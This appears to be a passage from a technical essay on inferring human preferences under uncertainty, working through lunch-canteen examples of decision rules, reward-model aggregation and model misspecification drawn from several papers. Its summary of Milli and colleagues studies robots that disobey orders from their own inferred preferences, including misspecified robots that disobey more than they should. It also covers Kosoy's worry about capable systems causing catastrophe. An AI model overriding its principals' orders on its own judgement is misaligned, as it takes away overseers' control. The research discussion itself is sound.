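The largest regret from serving laksa is $-\max(P_1,P_2)$, and the largest regret from keeping the usual lunch is $P_3$. At the estimates these are 0.32 and 0.30, so the plug-in rule keeps the usual lunch. But the larger of two uncertain numbers tends to exceed the estimate of either one. For two independent Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviation, the larger exceeds their mean by an average of the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt\pi$, which is 0.028 here.

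| Decision | Largest regret at the estimates | Largest regret, averaged over the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Serve laksa | 0.320 | 0.292 |
| Keep the usual lunch | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The averaged score therefore favours laksa. The MAP estimate of $P$ equals its posterior mean here, so plugging in the mean also fails. The mean was enough when payoffs were linear in the unknowns, but the largest regret is not linear in $P$.

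Christensen and colleagues find the same effect in real data from 14 randomised trials of job training. They ask whether to offer job training to young people in Germany, assuming that effects differ between populations by no more than a multiple of the differences in their characteristics. For young men, an American and a Brazilian study give nearly the same lower bound, −0.319 and −0.330, with typical standard errors of 0.034. The plug-in rule rejects the programme, while the averaging rule accepts it. For young women, one study clearly sets each bound, and both rules accept the programme.

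The rules disagree only on close decisions. With a hundred times as much data, the correction in the laksa example would be 0.003, and the rules would differ only if the two largest regrets were within 0.003 of each other.

In another of the paper's applications, which is closer to preference inference, a seller has seen what shoppers buy at two sets of prices and wants to set a third. With two goods and three price lines that cross each other, there are nine possible combinations of past purchases, seven of which are consistent with some stable preferences. Adding the new prices gives 21 combinations, 16 of which are consistent. The seller can then compute the lowest and highest average revenue that the past purchases allow, without assuming a noisy-choice model.

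Choosing by plain expected payoff also requires a prior for where $\theta$ lies within its range, and the data never update this part of the prior. *Derivation.* If the canteen considers every value in the range equally likely, the expected value of laksa is the average midpoint, $(-0.292+0.300)/2=0.004$, and it serves laksa. If it expects $\theta$ to lie a quarter of the way up, the expected value is −0.144, and it keeps the usual lunch. More observations of ramen, green curry and pho would not reconcile the two priors.

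Christensen and colleagues avoid this prior by taking the worst case, so Armstrong's objection to the minimum rule applies here too. For the person who always orders curry, this criterion picks the set meal because its worst-case regret is 0.5 instead of 2, no matter how likely it is that the person likes curry.

Which rule is optimal here also depends heavily on the criterion. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study similar problems with Gaussian data and prove that every rule is *admissible*, including the plug-in rule and rules that ignore the data. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. If one rule serves laksa more often than another at some $P$ where $\theta$ can have either sign, it does worse for one of the signs. A rule that never does worse than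 another must therefore serve laksa exactly as often at every such $P$, and with Gaussian data this makes the two rules identical.

Their other results are hardly more helpful to someone who wants a single answer. The maximin rule keeps the status quo whatever the data, which was Savage's objection to it. If the range is wide enough, infinitely many rules share the lowest maximum regret, and each of them sometimes chooses at random. The case for averaging over $P$ therefore depends on wanting a low average of worst-case regrets, since no weaker requirement excludes the alternatives.

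### Choices made in doubt

Some choices reveal much more about a person's preferences than others. Suppose a person with a mild nut allergy decides each day whether to eat the dish of the day. If they always know from the label whether the dish contains nuts, they eat the safe dishes and refuse the others, and their choices don't show how much they mind a reaction compared with missing a good lunch. If the label gives only a probability of nuts, the probability at which they start to refuse shows how they weigh the two.

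Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, turn this into a theorem. A person makes yes-or-no decisions, and the observer knows the probability $q$ that "yes" is correct in each case. A wrong "yes" costs $c$ and a wrong "no" costs $1-c$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. The best rule is to say yes when $q\ge c$, so learning the person's preferences means finding the threshold. Any threshold that fits all the observed decisions is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after

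$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ is roughly the density of cases near the threshold.

The estimate can be more than $\varepsilon$ too high only if no observed case fell within $\varepsilon$ above $c$, and the chance of that is at most $(1-p_c\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-p_c\varepsilon m}$. The same upper limit applies to the chance that the estimate is more than $\varepsilon$ too low, since that requires that no observed case fell within $\varepsilon$ below $c$. Setting the sum of these two upper limits equal to $\delta$ gives the bound.

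If $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating an ordinary choice probability that precisely takes about 740 picks. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that every method needs at least about $\ln(1/(2\delta))/(8p_c\varepsilon)$ decisions in the worst case. When the decisions involve no uncertainty, for every method there is some person whose threshold it misses by $\varepsilon$ or more at least half the time, however many decisions it uses.

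*Derivation.* With a uniform prior on $c$, the posterior is uniform between the highest $q$ at which the person said no and the lowest at which they said yes. Every threshold in that gap ties for the MAP estimate, and the posterior mean is the midpoint of the gap. The choice of threshold matters little for later decisions of the same kind. A threshold that is off by $e$ causes mistakes only for cases between it and the true threshold, and each mistake loses at most $e$. If cases are evenly spread, the expected regret is $e^2/2$ per decision, or 0.00125 for an error of 0.05.

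This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell make two strong normative assumptions: that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one, which excludes the person who aims to fail, and that the person decides optimally. They can relax the second assumption. If the observer knows that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the same bound holds with probabilities based on those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor ignores, the number of decisions needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the result requires a further smoothness condition. If the observer knows only that the doctor is close to optimal, even unlimited data does not identify the threshold.

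### Misjudging how careful a person is

Real systems have to guess how reliably people choose what they value. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far, and then obeys or does something else. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the person follows the noisy-choice model. If the robot's model is correct, a robot that acts on the posterior mean weights gets at least as much reward on average as one that always obeys.

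Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong value for the noise parameter $\alpha$ does not change the actions of a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, but can change those of a robot that uses the posterior mean. The likelihood depends on the weights $\theta$ only through the product $\alpha\theta$, so if the robot halves $\alpha$, the maximum-likelihood weights double and every option keeps its rank. The posterior mean does not rescale in this way because the prior has a fixed scale. A robot that assumes noisier choices gives the data less influence relative to the prior.

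*Derivation.* The MAP estimate has the same weakness unless the prior is flat. Let $d$ be soup's utility minus curry's, with a Gaussian prior of mean −1 and variance 1, and suppose the person picks soup in four of five comparisons. The log posterior has a single peak, and its slope at $d=0$ is $1.5\alpha-1$, so the MAP decision is soup if $\alpha>\tfrac23$ and curry if $\alpha<\tfrac23$. The posterior means below come from numerical integration.

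| Assumed $\alpha$ | Maximum-likelihood estimate of $d$ | MAP estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

If the true $\alpha$ is 1, a system that assumes 0.5 serves curry under both the MAP and the posterior rule, while the maximum-likelihood system serves soup. The maximum-likelihood system is unaffected by the error in $\alpha$, but its decision can still be wrong. If the person chose soup three times out of five, the posterior decision under the correct $\alpha$ is curry, but the maximum-likelihood system still serves soup because it ignores the prior information about people like this one.

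Milli and colleagues also like maximum likelihood because it is cautious at the start. After a single order, a robot that uses it obeys if any weights would make the ordered action the best one, provided that the limit on the size of the weights is large enough. Robots that use the posterior mean or the MAP estimate may disobey such an order, and the MAP robot may disobey even when the posterior-mean robot would obey.

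Leaving out a feature that the person cares about does more damage than including an irrelevant one. For instance, an assistant whose model has no feature for nuts will treat a refusal of peanut curry as evidence against curry. Milli and colleagues simulated both errors for the maximum-likelihood robot only, with ten possible actions and random features and weights. A robot with irrelevant extra features still earned more than blind obedience would have, and eventually earned as much as possible. A robot with missing features could earn less than blind obedience, and it disobeyed more often than it should have.

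Averaging over the posterior is unlikely to solve this, because the posterior covers only the weights of the listed features. As orders accumulate, it normally concentrates on the same wrong weights as the maximum-likelihood estimate. Milli and colleagues propose a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and counts how often its estimate from each order alone would have led it to obey. With the right features, those estimates should lead it to obey nearly every time, so if they don't, the robot keeps obeying orders. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

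### One utility for many people

Reward models usually fit one utility function to answers from many people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove in *The Sign Estimator* that this function can be wrong about the average person no matter how much data there is.

In one of their examples, most people mildly prefer a new option and a minority strongly dislikes it. Say the canteen wants to put coriander in everything. For 70% of people this raises utility by 1, and for the other 30% it lowers utility by 10, so the average change is −2.3. *Derivation.* Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of answers in favour is

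$$0.7\times\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}+0.3\times\frac{1}{1+e^{10}}\approx 0.512.$$

A single utility of $\ln(0.512/0.488)\approx+0.05$ reproduces this share. With enough answers the posterior concentrates around that value, so the MAP decision and the posterior decision are both to add coriander. The share would hardly change if the minority's dislike were a thousand times stronger.

Answers can show only so much strength of preference, since someone who minds a great deal can do no more than say no every time. Aouad and colleagues show that when the differences in features between options are Gaussian, the fitted weights point in the direction of a weighted average of everyone's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to the average variance of their answers. People who care a lot therefore count least, because their answers are predictable.

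Their remedy is to choose the utilities that agree with as many answers as possible, without trying to match the shares. If individual utilities are symmetric around the average, the majority prefers whichever option has the higher average utility, and this *sign estimator* ranks the options correctly in the limit. For linear utilities, the error in the direction of the weights falls at a rate of $n^{-1/3}$. In a simulation of people modelled on real ones, which did not impose symmetry, the estimated weights were 41 degrees from the true average weights, compared with 63 degrees for the usual method. Disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%.

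The symmetry assumption matters, though. In the coriander example 51.2% of answers are in favour, so the sign estimator also recommends coriander.

A more realistic model would give each person their own utilities, but one answer per person cannot show how much people differ. The same 51.2% would result if everyone had a utility of 0.05 (derivation). With two answers from each person, the canteen could tell that its customers differ, because 37% would say yes both times in the mixed population, compared with 26% if everyone were alike. It would still have trouble telling a dislike of 10 from a dislike of 20, since people with either would almost always say no. It would therefore again know the average utility only to within a range.

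### People who are still finding out

All the models so far assume that people know what they like, but a newcomer to the canteen may need weeks to find out. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning their own preferences from experience, when the observer sees the person's choices but not how much the person enjoyed them.

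They first assume only that the person's average shortfall per pick eventually vanishes. The observer can then learn what is best for the person by copying their latest pick. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 plus the person's total shortfall. But the observer cannot learn how good each option is. Someone who picks curry every day from five dishes might value curry at 1 and the others at 0, or value all five at 0.2. The person has no shortfall in either case, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the picks.

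This is enough for an assistant that orders the person's usual lunch, but not for one that has to weigh a compromise. *Derivation.* Suppose pasta comes with a discount worth 0.1. If the person values all dishes equally, ordering curry has a regret of 0.1. If they value only curry, ordering pasta has a regret of 0.9. The decision depends on the prior odds between these two accounts of their preferences, which never change.

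Mistakes carry information about the size of preferences, so a noisier person is easier to read. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also consider someone who follows the noisy-choice model with current beliefs about the utilities, and whose beliefs gradually converge to the truth. The observer takes logarithms of the pick frequencies to estimate the utilities. After $t$ picks, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, no utility is off by more than

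$$\frac{2}{\alpha\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2Kt/\epsilon)}{t}}+\frac{f(t)}{\kappa t},$$

once the utilities have a fixed sum. Here $\kappa$ is the smallest pick probability, true or observed, and $f(t)$ limits the total error in the person's beliefs so far. The first term is the observer's sampling error, and the second is what the person's own learning adds.

*Derivation.* Take five dishes, $\alpha=1$, $\kappa=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $f(t)=\sqrt t$. After 1,000 picks the bound is 3.4, which is useless because the utilities can differ by at most $\ln 6\approx1.8$. After a million picks it is 0.13. The person's learning contributes less than a tenth of the bound in both cases, so for a learner of this kind the observer's shortage of data matters more. The bound assumes the person eventually follows the noisy-choice model exactly, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that real people may not.

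### When no model on the list is true

The guarantees for choosing among many candidate models assumed that one of them was true. If none is, the posterior usually concentrates on the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which may not be the one that leads to the best decisions.

*Derivation.* In the earlier fishless caterer example, ordering is worthwhile only if the person wants fish less than one day in 51. Suppose the system gives equal prior weight to two models, both of which are wrong.

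| | Curry | Pasta | Fish | KL divergence from the truth | Order from the caterer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0 | No |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.029 | Yes |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.089 | No |

The log odds in favour of model A grow by 0.059 per lunch on average, so the odds are about 400 to 1 after 100 typical lunches. Model B is exactly right about fish, the only thing that matters to this decision, but far off about curry. Both the MAP estimate and the posterior decision eventually lead to ordering from the caterer, with a regret of $51\times0.03-1=0.53$ a day. More data does not correct this, because it only increases the odds in favour of model A.

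In this example neither rule can learn the truth from its short list, but an infinite list can be worse. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct an infinite list for which the posterior never settles on the best model, even though that model is on the list and has a fixed prior weight.

In a lunch version of the example, each model predicts whether the person will accept the dish of the day. To turn a prediction into a probability, the system assumes that a model errs at the same rate on every kind of day. One good model is wrong 20% of the time on every kind of day. Each of infinitely many rivals is always right on easy days, which make up 30% of the total, and wrong half the time on the rest, so it is wrong 35% of the time overall. The rivals' error rates differ between easy days and other days, so none of them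 fits the assumption.

*Derivation.* After $m$ days, a given rival has a perfect record with probability about $2^{-0.7m}$, so at least one of the first $2^{0.7m}$ rivals is likely to have one. With a prior that falls off slowly, naming that rival takes about $0.7m$ bits. The good model takes almost no bits to name, but describing which days it got wrong takes $H(0.2)\,m\approx0.722m$ bits, where $H(\mu)=-\mu\log_2\mu-(1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu)$. The rival with the perfect record therefore has the shorter total description and the higher posterior probability. That rival errs the next day, and another takes its place.

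The MAP decision is therefore wrong on 35% of days, however long the record grows. Grünwald and Langford prove that the full posterior does no better in the limit. Averaging over rival models that fit the record by luck does not help on hard days, because their predictions on those days are all random. The gap in error rate from the best model can be as large as 16 percentage points, when the best model errs 20% of the time.

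The posterior mixture's total logarithmic score is still nearly as good as the good model's, by the argument that gave the $\ln(1/w)$ bound. But what matters for the canteen is the number of wrong guesses, which can be large even when the logarithmic score is good. Grünwald and Langford use the score to show that if the best model errs at rate $\mu$, the posterior's long-run average error rate is at most $H(\mu)$. This bound is 8% for $\mu=0.01$ and 72% for $\mu=0.2$, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

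A rule that looks at error rates directly avoids the trap. Grünwald and Langford prove that choosing the model with the lowest upper bound on its error rate works for any prior that gives every model some weight. *Derivation.* One such bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, and for a large $m$ it is about

$$\text{observed error rate}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/w)}{2m}}.$$

For the lucky rival, $\ln(1/w)$ is about $0.7m\ln2$, so its bound is $0+0.49$. The bound for the good model approaches 0.20. This rule uses the same prior weights as the MAP decision and the posterior decision, but it differs from both.

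Kosoy raises the same problem for regret bounds in AI alignment, including her own. If a person's beliefs are too complex for the system to represent, a bound that assumes an accurate model gives no guarantee. The system may still learn some of those beliefs and act on them. Kosoy worries about systems of intermediate capability, which are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but too limited to infer that they shouldn't.

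She therefore proposes a second requirement that does not rely on an accurate model. For any event the system can observe, suppose that somebody acts as well as possible by the person's own standards from then on. The person should be no worse off, on average, than if the system had followed a safe default until that event. A system without a good model can't be expected to achieve low regret, but it might meet this weaker condition by testing its predictions of the person's answers on randomly chosen questions. These tests need no prior over the person's beliefs. The system would keep to the default where its predictions fail.

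Kosoy is not sure the requirement can be met. A system can become confident about how a person would answer a question, but it cannot rule out that some argument the person has not yet heard would change their answer.
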